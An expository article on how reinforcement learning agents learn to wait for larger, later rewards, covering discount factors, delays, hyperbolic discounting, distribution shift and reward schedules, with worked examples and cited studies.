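# Learned patience in reinforcement learning agents and how it fails when the environment changes

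## What does it mean for a learning agent to be patient?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment, and a reward is a number that the environment returns after an action. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The action that brings the most reward immediately is often not the one that brings the most overall. For example, a robot that collects empty cans does well by searching without a break, but only until its battery runs flat.

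An agent is patient when it passes up a small immediate reward and later collects a larger one. The word describes behaviour and doesn't imply feeling or effort of will. Patience is learned when it comes from training rather than a hand-written rule. Learned patience is useful because many tasks give a reward only at the end, but it can fail when the environment changes because the agent learned to wait under particular delays and risks.

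### The loop and the return

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, it receives an observation, picks an action, and then gets a reward and a new observation. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games of chess, where each episode ends and the next starts afresh. Other tasks, like running a refinery, have no natural end.

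Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onward. Most methods give later rewards less weight:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1 distant rewards count almost in full. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Researchers call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead the objective reaches.

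An agent can't compute a return until the rewards have arrived, so many agents learn to estimate it. The value function gives this estimate for a given state, or for a given action in that state. A state can give no reward and still have a high value, because large rewards tend to follow it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first on its list of practical pitfalls. The difference is crucial to patience, because waiting may bring no reward at any step, and then only the rewards expected later can make it the better action.

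### One now or two later

In a minimal example, an agent starts each episode with a reward of 1 available and has two actions, take and wait. If it takes the reward, the episode ends. If it waits, the reward is still available at the next step. If it keeps waiting, it receives a reward of 2 instead, 20 steps after it could first have taken the 1, and the episode ends. The reward of 1 is the smaller-sooner option, and the reward of 2 is the larger-later option.

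Taking the 1 immediately gives a return of 1 whatever the discount factor. Waiting gives $2\gamma^{20}$. This is about 1.64 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so waiting is better, and about 0.24 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so taking the 1 is better. The two options tie at a value of $\gamma$ in between. The value of waiting also rises as the larger reward gets closer. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 1.64 at the start, 1.81 halfway through and 1.98 with one step to go, while the alternative stays at 1. So if waiting was the better choice at the start and nothing changes, it remains better until the end.

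It matters that the episode ends with either reward. If a new reward of 1 appeared at every step, an agent could collect twenty of them in the time it takes to earn one reward of 2, so taking the smaller reward would be the better choice.

The example is a simplified version of a task from psychology. Mischel and Ebbesen (1970), in *Attention in Delay of Gratification*, had preschool children wait for a treat they preferred and measured how long each child waited before settling for a lesser one. Ainslie (1974), in *Impulse control in pigeons*, offered pigeons a little food at once for pecking a key and more food later for not pecking it, and most birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. But when an earlier peck at a key of another colour removed the immediate option in advance, three of the ten birds consistently made that peck. Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*,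 had already found that whether pigeons kept the small reward available depended on how far off the choice was. Grosch and Neuringer (1981), in *Self-control in pigeons under the Mischel paradigm*, then gave pigeons a version of the children's task in which a peck ended the wait. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) compares Mischel's children to a deep reinforcement learning agent in a flower-picking game.

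### What an agent needs in order to learn to wait

First, the objective has to favour the 2. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it does not, and more training will only make the agent take the 1 more reliably. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares waiting decisions across biology, economics and machine learning, describes reinforcement learning agents as "made impatient by design" for this reason. It adds that the field mostly picks the discount factor for computational convenience. A strong preference for early reward can therefore be an engineering default, not an intended judgement about time.

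The agent must also receive the 2 at some point, because it can't learn by trial and error about a reward it has never received. Suppose an untrained agent is equally likely to take or wait at each step. It reaches the 2 only if it declines the 1 twenty times in a row, which happens in about one episode in a million. In half of all episodes it takes the 1 on the first step, and each time training makes taking a little more likely. Such an agent might never learn to wait, even with a discount factor of 1, which gives it no built-in preference for early reward.

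The agent then has to learn that waiting led to the 2. After one lucky episode, it has a single reward preceded by twenty decisions, and working out which of them led to the reward is the problem of credit assignment. The simplest methods update the value of each state using the estimate for the next state. The first time the agent receives the 2, only the estimate for the step just before it changes. The agent needs many more visits before the estimate for the start of the episode rises.

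Liotet distinguishes two situations, both called delayed reward, in the doctoral thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In the first, rewards are sparse because a designer concentrates them in one step, as in chess, where scoring the result is much easier than scoring each move. Liotet ties this to exploration, the problem of finding the reward in the first place. In the second, each step has its own well-defined reward, but the agent collects it some steps late and must assign it to the right step. Liotet observes that late collection usually affects how fast an agent learns more than how well it performs in the end.

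These agents look the same from the outside because they all take the reward of 1, but they need different remedies. Raising $\gamma$ does not help an agent that has never reached the reward of 2. If an agent's objective ranks a reward of 2 in twenty steps below a reward of 1 now, demonstrations of successful waiting will not change which option is best for it, no matter how many it sees.

### Late observations and late actions

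Delays can also occur between the agent and its environment, even when rewards are not late. The agent may see the state as it was some steps ago (an observation delay), or its action may take effect only some steps later (an action delay). Sensors, data links and slow computation all cause such delays; Liotet mentions that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, needed more than 30 seconds to compute its first move against Lee Sedol. This problem differs from delayed reward because the agent has to act without knowing the state in which its action will apply. Liotet proves that a longer delay lowers the highest return any policy can reach.

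The standard fix is to give the policy the last state it observed and all the actions it has chosen since. This provides all the information the agent could have, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the lag. With two actions and a lag of 20 steps, each state has about a million possible action histories.

In the 1-or-2 example, the agent sees the current state at every step and its actions take effect immediately, so only the payoff is delayed. If the agent took the 1 because its observations lagged by three steps and it had not yet seen a signal that the 2 was about to arrive, the problem would be late information, and raising the discount factor would not address it.

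"Waiting" has another sense in *Let it Cook* (2026), which trains agents to consult their policy less often when this doesn't reduce task reward. In one test environment, a soup has to cook, and the agent learns to commit to a single 15-step pause instead of deciding again at each step. The agent doesn't give up a smaller reward by pausing, so this is economy rather than patience.

### When the environment changes

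Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. The term comes from statistics, where the training situations are treated as draws from one probability distribution and the later situations as draws from another. In the example, the wait might grow from 20 steps to 30. The reward of 2 might shrink, or each step might carry a new risk, called a hazard, of losing it before the agent can collect it. A light that signals its approach might change colour. Another agent might appear that can take the reward of 1. Some of these changes alter which option is better. A change in the light's colour does not, but it may still disrupt the policy.

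A common source of shift is the move from simulation to a physical machine. Liotet notes that engineers often leave the lags of real sensors and motors out of their simulators, and that performance can then drop in the real system. An agent can also cause a shift through its own behaviour. Liotet describes how, in imitation learning, an agent copying an expert's choices can make one small error, reach states where it knows little about what the expert would do, and make further errors there. Similarly, an agent that has always received the reward of 2 at step 20 has never seen step 21. If the reward now comes at step 25, the agent's choices in the steps between depend on how its network responds to inputs it has never encountered.

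### When lost patience is a failure

An agent that waited reliably in training may stop waiting after the environment shifts. This change in behaviour is a failure only if the agent's return in the new conditions is lower than a different policy could have achieved there from the same observations. The return in training is the wrong baseline, because a poorer environment lowers the return of every policy. The comparison also has to run over many episodes. If the reward of 2 fails to arrive one time in ten, without warning, waiting is still the better policy even though it sometimes ends badly.

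The figures below apply this test to the example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and an agent that learned to wait.

| Conditions after training | Return from taking the 1 | Average return from waiting | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 2 after 20 steps | 1 | 1.64 | giving up |
| 2 after 30 steps | 1 | 1.48 | giving up |
| 2 after 200 steps | 1 | 0.27 | waiting |
| Later reward shrinks to 1.1, after 20 steps | 1 | 0.90 | waiting |
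| 2 after 20 steps, but half of all waits end with nothing | 1 | 0.82 | waiting |

An agent loses about a third of the return available to it if it stops waiting when the delay grows to 30 steps, and almost three quarters if it waits out a delay of 200 steps. In the second case it looks patient throughout, but it may be repeating a habit that used to work. It may also have learned to pursue something other than the reward of 2, a fault called goal misgeneralization.

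Whether an agent's patience has failed depends on the discount factor used to measure its return, so a claim of failure means little without one. Without discounting, a reward of 2 after 200 steps is still better than a reward of 1, and the agent that gave up made the mistake. This matters when designers choose $\gamma$ for convenience but care about total reward, because an agent can then act optimally under its own objective and still fail to maximize theirs.

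Observers misread early exits in people as well. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children could wait up to 900 seconds for a second marshmallow. The baseline group waited 734 seconds on average. Among children who had first experienced failed commitments, the average was 535 seconds if the outcome had been bad and 394 seconds if it had been good. A broken promise is evidence about whether the second marshmallow will come, so waiting less is a reasonable response and need not mean that those children had less self-control. Tannira and Bettencourt argue more generally that favouring the present is rational, not a defect of character, when the hazard is high.

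The hardest case for an agent is when it cannot tell what has changed. Suppose step 20 passes without the reward of 2, and the reward of 1 is still available. If the delay has grown to 25 steps, the agent should keep waiting. If the 2 is gone for good, it should take the 1 immediately. The agent observes the same thing at step 21 in both cases, so the best policy depends on how likely each explanation is. When a longer wait so far predicts a longer remaining wait, the best policy can be to keep waiting for a limited time and then give up. If the 2 always arrived at step 20 during training, the agent has had no chance to learn these probabilities.

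## How does discounting decide whether an agent waits?

In the 1-or-2 example, waiting was the better choice at γ = 0.99 and the worse one at γ = 0.9. The answer switches where the discounted value of the later reward equals the reward available now. For a smaller reward $S$, a larger reward $L$ and a delay of $D$ steps, waiting is better when

$$\gamma^D L > S, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \gamma > (S/L)^{1/D}.$$

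If an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait 20 steps for a reward of 2, the two options are worth the same when the discount factor γ is $0.5^{1/20}$, or about 0.966. An agent that has learned its objective perfectly therefore waits at γ = 0.97 and takes the 1 at γ = 0.96.

Solving for the delay instead gives the longest wait that is still worthwhile, $D < \ln(L/S)/(-\ln\gamma)$.

| γ | Effective horizon | Longest wait worth making for a doubled reward | Later reward needed to justify giving up 1 for 20 steps |
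|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6 steps | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 13 steps | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 68 steps | 1.22 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 692 steps | 1.02 |

Only the ratio of the rewards matters, so multiplying both by ten does not change how long the agent should wait. The longest worthwhile wait grows with the logarithm of that ratio, so even a much larger reward justifies a fairly small increase in waiting. At γ = 0.99, an agent offered an immediate reward of 1 should wait up to 68 steps for a reward of 2, 137 steps for a reward of 4, and 687 steps for a reward of 1,000.

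The effective horizon is better read as the timescale on which the weights of future rewards shrink than as a cutoff. A reward that arrives exactly at the horizon still has about 37% of its full weight. An agent with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 100 steps, but it should pass up an immediate reward of 1 and wait 200 steps for anything above 7.5.

A higher γ doesn't always favour the option with the later reward, because it also gives more weight to any losses that follow. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes two small environments in which the agent chooses once between a left and a right branch. In the first, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 200 four steps later. The right branch becomes the better choice between γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5 and remains so at higher values. In the second, the left branch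 also gives 10, but the right branch gives nothing, then 50, then −50. The right branch is better only at intermediate values of γ. At low values the 50 is discounted too heavily to outweigh the 10, and at high values the loss that follows nearly cancels the gain.

### Discounting as risk

A discount factor can represent risk as well as a preference about time. Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but each step has a 1% chance of ending the episode with no reward. The chance of lasting 20 steps is $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, so a reward of 2 at the end is worth 1.64 on average. Waiting had the same value with γ = 0.99 and no risk.

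Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that, for every policy, state and action, discounting is exactly equivalent to a constant risk of losing all future reward at each step. If the hazard is a known constant rate λ, the chance of surviving $t$ steps is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which equals the usual discount $\gamma^t$ when $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$. An agent with γ = 0.95 therefore acts as though each step carried a 5% risk of losing all future reward, even in a simulator without that risk.

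When waiting carries a risk of ending the episode, the discount factor is multiplied by the chance of surviving each step. At γ = 0.99, a 2% risk per step of ending the episode with nothing gives a combined factor of 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.970. This is just above the threshold for waiting, which is worth 1.09. With a 3% risk, the factor falls to 0.960 and waiting is worth 0.89, so the agent should take the immediate reward of 1. An agent that trains in a risky environment already experiences failed waits, which lower its returns, so a designer who also reduces γ to allow for that risk counts it twice.

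Under this equivalence, using a single γ means assuming that the hazard is the same at every step and known in advance. Fedus and colleagues point out that real hazards may vary over time and depend on the policy, since an agent that enters dangerous places raises its own risk.

### When the reward grows during the wait

Many waits have no fixed end. A fruit ripens or a resource builds up, and the agent has to decide when to collect it. Tannira and Bettencourt's rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than it loses value through discounting, and to collect when the two rates are equal. The discount rate is $\rho = -\ln\gamma$, so a reward $R(\tau)$ collected at time $\tau$ is worth $R(\tau)e^{-\rho\tau}$. This value rises as long as the proportional growth rate of $R$ exceeds $\rho$.

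When a reward grows by the same amount at every step, its proportional growth rate at time τ is $1/\tau$, because each addition is a smaller fraction of what is already there. The best time to collect is when this rate has fallen to the discount rate ρ, at $\tau = 1/\rho$. With ρ = 0.05, this is time 20. A rate of 0.05 corresponds to γ ≈ 0.951 and an effective horizon of 20.5 steps, so an agent should let a steadily growing reward build up for roughly one effective horizon.

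At time 15, waiting another five steps increases the reward by 33%. The agent needs at least 28% to make up for the delay, so it waits. At time 20, waiting another five steps adds only 25%, so it collects the reward, even though its discount rate hasn't changed. Tannira and Bettencourt stress that slower reward growth produces the same choices as steeper discounting. Someone who sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether the agent discounts the future steeply or the reward is growing too slowly to be worth the wait.

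If the reward's growth rate and the discount rate are both constant, there is no best time to stop waiting. A reward that grows by 2% a step always grows faster than a discount factor of γ = 0.99 shrinks its value, so the optimal agent never collects it unless the episode has a time limit.

When rewards jump, the rule should use the average growth rate over the whole wait. In the 1-or-2 example, the available reward stays at 1 for nineteen steps and then doubles. An agent that compared rates one step at a time would take the 1, because the growth rate at the start is zero. Over all 20 steps, the average growth rate is 0.035 per step, which is higher than the discount rate of 0.010 at γ = 0.99, so waiting is better.

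An agent may also give up immediate reward for information that could raise its later rewards. In another example from Tannira and Bettencourt, an agent can take a safe reward at every step or try a risky option that is either always good or always bad, and it learns which after one try. Suppose the safe option gives 0.5, and the risky one gives 1 if good and 0 if bad, with a 10% chance of being good. Trying the risky option lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.4 but gives the agent a 10% chance of earning an extra 0.5 at every later step. The try is worthwhile only if γ exceeds about 0.89. Below that, an agent that plans its exploration optimally never finds out whether the risky option is better. Agents that explore by adding random actions may still find out by chance.

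### An unknown hazard gives hyperbolic discounting

Discounting is exponential when the hazard is constant and known. If the hazard is constant within each episode but the agent doesn't know its value, discounting is no longer exponential. Peter Sozou worked out the consequences in 1998, and Fedus and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning.

Suppose small hazards are more likely than large ones, with the probabilities following an exponential distribution of mean $k$. For any particular λ, the chance of surviving to time $t$ is still $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging this over the possible hazards gives

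$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda \;=\; \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward's weight falls steeply at first and then flattens as the delay grows. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) calculate in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that, with $k = 1$, the first step of delay halves the weight and the tenth multiplies it by 10/11.

The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time probably faces a low hazard. If the hazard were high, the reward would usually have disappeared early. One more step of waiting is therefore less risky than the first one was. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) formalize this with Bayes' rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. For the distribution above, the expected hazard after surviving $t$ steps is $k/(1+kt)$. With $k = 0.1$, it starts at 0.1 per step, falls to 0.033 after 20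 steps and reaches 0.01 after 90.

Other distributions give other curves. The narrower the range of possible hazards, the closer the curve comes to an exponential.

Experiments on people, monkeys, rats and pigeons have found discounting that fits a hyperbola better than an exponential, but this pattern doesn't show that they are hedging against unknown risks. Tannira and Bettencourt note that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in humans and animals. Uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can also produce a hyperbolic curve, and do Nascimento (2019), in *Rational hyperbolic discounting*, derives one from people's difficulty in distinguishing payments that are small compared with their wealth.

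### Preference reversal

Under exponential discounting, delaying two rewards equally multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Under hyperbolic discounting, the order can change. In the table, an agent with $k = 0.1$ chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2 that always comes 20 steps later.

| Steps until the 1 | Value of the 1 | Value of the 2 | Preferred |
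|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.40 | the 2 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.57 | the 1 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | the 1 |

When the smaller reward (1) is 20 steps away, the agent ranks the larger reward (2) higher. Once the smaller reward is less than 10 steps away, the agent ranks it higher. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.95 would rank the smaller reward higher at every distance, because the larger reward's discounted value would always be 72% of the smaller one's.

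This explains why some of Ainslie's pigeons pecked a key that removed the immediate option in advance. An agent whose preferences will reverse can benefit, by its current preferences, from removing that option while it still prefers the larger reward. An agent that discounts exponentially gains nothing by doing so, since it will make the same choice later anyway.

Whether an unknown hazard justifies the reversal depends on the step from which the agent starts discounting. Suppose it plans at step 0 to skip a reward of 1 at step 20 and collect a reward of 2 at step 40. If it reaches step 20 and discounts as if it were back at step 0, it values the 2 at 0.67 and takes the 1. But surviving 20 steps is evidence against a high hazard. The chance of surviving to step 40, given survival to step 20, is (1/5)/(1/3), or 0.6. The 2 is therefore worth 1.2, and the agent should keep to its plan. An agent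 at step 0 choosing between 1 immediately and 2 after 20 steps has no such evidence and should take the 1.

The hazard argument therefore supports a policy that depends on how much time has passed, but not an agent that plans to wait and then abandons the plan without learning anything new. Fedus and colleagues illustrate this reversal with a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today, yet would choose the larger sum if the dates were 365 and 366 days away. Waiting makes sense in the second case if a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for another day. If the year then passes with the promise intact, the person still has good reason to wait the extra day.

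### Building hyperbolic values out of exponential ones

Most reinforcement learning algorithms can't use a hyperbolic discount directly. They learn the value of a state from the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This works because each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. With hyperbolic discounting, the factor for each step depends on how many steps of delay came before it.

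Fedus and colleagues get around this with an identity:

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^{kt}\,d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

With $k = 1$, averaging $\gamma^t$ over all discount factors between 0 and 1 gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The same averaging works for value functions, so an agent can learn many exponential values side by side, each with its own $\gamma$ and the ordinary update, and combine them into a hyperbolic one. An exact answer would need infinitely many discount factors, so the method uses a short list and adds up the results, each weighted by the gap to the next $\gamma$ on the list. A single neural network does most of the computation for all the values, with a small separate output for each $\gamma$.

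The Atari experiments used ten discount factors, none above 0.99, because learning can become unstable when γ is very close to 1. None of these factors has an effective horizon beyond 100 steps, so the approximation gives too little weight to rewards that arrive after very long delays, where a hyperbolic agent should be more patient than an exponential one.

Fedus and colleagues added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and ran it on 19 randomly chosen games with three training runs each. It did better than the original Rainbow on 14 of them. They then built a version that learned values for all ten discount factors but chose its actions with a single fixed γ, as Rainbow does. This version scored nearly as well as the full method, with no significant difference between them. Acting on hyperbolic values therefore had no measurable benefit. The improvement came from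 learning to predict rewards over several horizons at once, which probably gives the network a better internal description of the game.

Across all 60 games, the fixed-γ version of the agent that learned several horizons scored higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on 3. Its score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000 in Seaquest but fell from about 21,600 to under 900 in Private Eye. Each game had only three runs, so individual results like these may not be reliable.

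Atari games are a poor test of whether agents benefit from choosing actions by hyperbolically discounted value. Fedus and colleagues expect a benefit only when the hazard is unknown and the agent must weigh smaller, nearer rewards against larger, later ones, and the hazards in Atari games are narrow and repetitive. They built a small environment, Pathworld, with both features, and there hyperbolic discounting estimated the true value of each path more accurately than any single discount factor γ did.

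Another objection is that the Atari agent chooses its action from the current state and ignores elapsed time. Schultheis and colleagues and Moghimi and colleagues both point out that the best policy under hyperbolic discounting has to depend on elapsed time, as in the calculation at step 20 above. An agent that ignores time chooses the same way between the same options at step 0 and step 20, and one of those choices is wrong by its own discount function. Moghimi and colleagues built a version that tracks time and report that it learned faster and reached higher returns, including on Atari games. They compared two ways of discounting non-exponentially, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier finding that hyperbolic choice brought no gain over a fixed γ.

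Whether hyperbolic discounting makes an agent more patient also depends on its attitude to risk. Moghimi and colleagues built a grid where the agent must pick one of six targets, and the nearer ones are mostly bigger gambles. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average payoff, chose a closer target under hyperbolic discounting than under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8. Two risk-averse agents chose more distant targets under hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbola is steeper than the exponential over short delays and flatter over long ones, so it made a quick gamble more attractive to the risk-neutral agent and a distant, safer payoff more attractive to the risk-averse ones.

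Samiei and colleagues' agent also learns values for a range of discount factors, but it learns how to weight them too, and the weights can differ from state to state. They trained it on three grid tasks in sequence: collecting scattered rewards, reaching a distant goal, and reaching a large reward that disappears after a time limit, then gathering smaller ones. The agent earned between 36 and 40 points on every task, close to the score of the best single discount factor for each. In the last task it learned to reach the disappearing reward in every run, although in five runs it put most of its weight on discount factors that performed poorly when used alone. The environments were small, and the agent stored a separate value for every state. The designers also reset its learning and exploration rates at each switch, so it had help detecting that the task had changed.

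### Why designers keep γ below 1

If a designer cares about total reward, γ = 1 seems the obvious choice. Several practical problems push it down.

Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 per step in an endless task and one that earns 2 both have infinite returns, so they can't be ranked by return. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't always solve this, because a steady reward of 1 per step can still add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Schultheis and colleagues prove that the hyperbolic discount must fall faster than $1/(1+kt)$ for a steady stream of rewards to have a finite value.

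Discounting also makes learning converge. When an agent updates its estimate of a state's value from its estimates for later states, the update multiplies any error in the later estimates by γ. Repeated updates drive the error towards zero if γ is below 1, but this is not guaranteed at γ = 1.

A higher γ also makes each update noisier because it gives distant rewards more weight. A reward hundreds of steps away depends on hundreds of later actions and random events, so it varies widely between episodes and provides little information about the agent's current decision. A higher γ also magnifies small errors. If an agent overestimates every reward by 0.01, its estimate of the return is too high by 1 at γ = 0.99 and by 10 at γ = 0.999.

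A short horizon can also protect against overfitting, in which an agent learns accidental features of its training data. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several common learning methods, lowering γ is mathematically equivalent to leaving it unchanged and adding a penalty term to the training objective, a standard way to stop a model fitting noise. In the paper's experiments, how much this helped depended on the amount of data, how the data were distributed, and how quickly the process that generated them stopped depending on its starting point.

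The trade-off is clearest when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything itself. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates the γ used in training from the γ that defines the true goal. Lowering the training γ reduces the damage from gaps in the data, because the agent relies less on long chains of uncertain predictions, but it also moves the best policy away from the intended one. The bound on total error includes a term for each effect, so the best training γ lies between 0 and the true one. A lower value is better when the dataset is small or leaves out many situations.

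### Average reward

Another way to handle a task that never ends is to drop discounting and maximize the average reward per step. The agent then has no preference for early rewards as such. Waiting is a disadvantage only because it uses time in which the agent could have earned other rewards.

Under this criterion, the 1-or-2 choice is meaningless if it happens only once, because a single reward followed by nothing averages to zero over an endless future. Suppose instead that the choice recurs, and that each cycle lasts $P$ steps if the agent takes the 1 and $P + 20$ steps if it waits for the 2. Taking the 1 earns $1/P$ per step and waiting earns $2/(P+20)$, so waiting is better when $P$ is more than 20. The wait adds one unit of reward over 20 steps, or 0.05 per step, and is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise earn less than that. By this standard, the same agent should wait in a poor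 environment and be impatient in a rich one.

Multiplying the discounted objective by 1 − γ gives a value that approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1 (*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, 2021). Unlike the average reward, the discounted objective depends on where the agent starts whenever γ is below 1.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) makes a stronger case for average reward. A neural network usually can't represent the best action in every state, so training must compromise between states. One policy may then have a higher discounted value from some states and a second policy from others, which leaves no well-defined best policy in an endless task. Averaging over starting states would restore a ranking, but it would give a special role to the task's first few moments. The paper also argues that moving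 γ towards 1 doesn't remove the problem. This is compatible with the limit result, which describes the objective as γ approaches 1 but doesn't guarantee what an algorithm will learn at any γ below 1.

Discounting remains the most popular criterion despite these arguments, according to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), which reviews the reasons on both sides.

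### Training with one γ and scoring with another

Researchers usually judge agents by total undiscounted reward, even when they train with a discount. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021) gives simulated robot control as an example, where γ = 0.99 is the most common setting. For an episode of $T$ steps, the effective horizon covers the whole episode only if γ is at least $1 - 1/T$, which is 0.999 for 1,000 steps. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, a tenth of the episode it is scored on.

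There is a further mismatch in actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) using a separate value function (the critic). In theory, under a discounted objective, the critic should discount future rewards and the actor should learn less from later decisions, weighting a decision at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have less than 1% of the weight of the first one. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, observe that practitioners usually leave out the actor's weighting and keep the critic's discount. With γ = 0.99, the resulting agent treats early and late decisions as equally important but looks only about 100 steps ahead from each. When the real goal is total reward, Zhang and colleagues interpret the critic's discount as a tradeoff that biases the value estimates but makes them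 less noisy and easier for the network to represent.

This compromise often works. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022), the goal was total undiscounted reward over as many as 2,000 steps, and training with lower discount factors improved that score on every task. Samiei and colleagues also measured total reward in their grids and found something similar. For collecting 40 scattered rewards, the best horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were close together and about 32 when they were spread out. For reaching a distant goal, almost any horizon from 8 to 512 steps worked, and no discounting was among the worst settings. Fewer horizons worked well on the task with the disappearing reward. Horizons of 64 and 128 steps did best, 32 was slightly worse, and everything outside that range did much worse.

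A low training γ is risky when the agent has to give something up now to do better later. An agent that collects scattered rewards is usually heading towards more of them, so a short horizon does little harm. In the 1-or-2 example, the early reward ends the episode, so the agent must pass it up to get the larger one. Lowering γ from 0.97 to 0.95 to stabilize training takes it below the threshold of 0.966, and the best policy under the new objective then earns half the total reward available.

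## Which reward schedules let an agent discover that waiting pays?

Waiting earns the higher discounted return in the 1-or-2 example at γ = 0.99, but an agent that waits with probability 0.5 at each step reaches the reward of 2 with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about once in a million episodes.

The odds of reaching the reward of 2 depend heavily on the agent's starting policy. An agent that waits with probability 0.9 at each step reaches it in about one episode in eight, while one that waits with probability 0.4 reaches it in about one in 91 million. Early training tends to lower this probability, so whether the agent ever finds the reward of 2 depends largely on the reward schedule, the pattern of rewards the environment gives along the way.

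### Three schedules for the same wait

The table compares three schedules that all give a reward of 2 after 20 steps. In one, an agent that stops early gets nothing. In another, it can take a constant reward of 1 at any time, as in the original example. In the last, the available reward grows by 0.05 per step, from 1 to 2. The figures are returns at γ = 0.99.

| Steps waited before stopping | Final reward only | Constant lure of 1 | Reward grows from 1 to 2 |
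|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The best policy under every schedule is to wait 20 steps, but the schedules differ in what an agent learns from waiting slightly longer than before. When the reward grows, each extra step raises the return, so the agent can improve gradually. For an agent that chooses at random, waiting on the first step gives an average return of 1.08, compared with 1 for taking the reward.

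With the constant lure, the same random agent averages 0.98 after waiting. This estimate is accurate, because an agent that will probably give up later gains nothing by waiting now. But training on this estimate makes the agent give up sooner, so waiting looks no better the next time.

A reward schedule is called sparse when rewards are rare and dense when they are frequent. When the only reward comes at the end, early episodes contain no information about which action is better, so the policy stays random and the odds stay at one in a million. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates the sparse case with a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward, the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. Without directed exploration, the number of episodes an agent needs grows exponentially with the length of the chain.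 The paper notes that the returns an agent gets at first in this chain resemble those in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its sparse rewards.

### Chains with a lure

Several standard test tasks add a small early reward to a chain of states. In the n-Chain task, which Malcolm Strens introduced in 2000, a forward action moves the agent one state along and gives no reward until the agent is at the end, while a return action sends it back to the start and always gives a small reward.

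*AIXIjs* (2017) uses a version without randomness and works out when going forward is better. If the small reward is $r_i$, the large one is $r_b$ and the chain has $N$ states, the agent should keep going when $N < r_b/r_i$. With rewards of 5 and 100 and a chain of six states, going forward earns 100 every six steps, or about 17 per step, while turning back earns 5 per step. Turning back would be better only if the chain had more than 20 states.

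Abel, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Exploratory Gradient Boosting for Reinforcement Learning in Complex Domains*, ran a five-state n-Chain with a reward of 100 at the end and 2 for turning back. Each action had the opposite effect 20% of the time. They compared three agents over 5,000 trials:

- Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, did worst when it explored by choosing actions uniformly at random.
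- Q-learning did better when its exploratory moves favoured actions it had tried less often.
- R-MAX did best. It builds a model of the environment and treats any action it has not tried enough as if it gave the highest possible reward, so it deliberately heads for unfamiliar states.

A five-state chain is a mild test of patience because the agent needs only four forward moves, and the random reversals help it make them. Even an agent that always tries to turn back moves forward four times in a row about once in 625 attempts. If the chain required 20 forward moves, that agent would make them all in a row about once in $10^{14}$ attempts.

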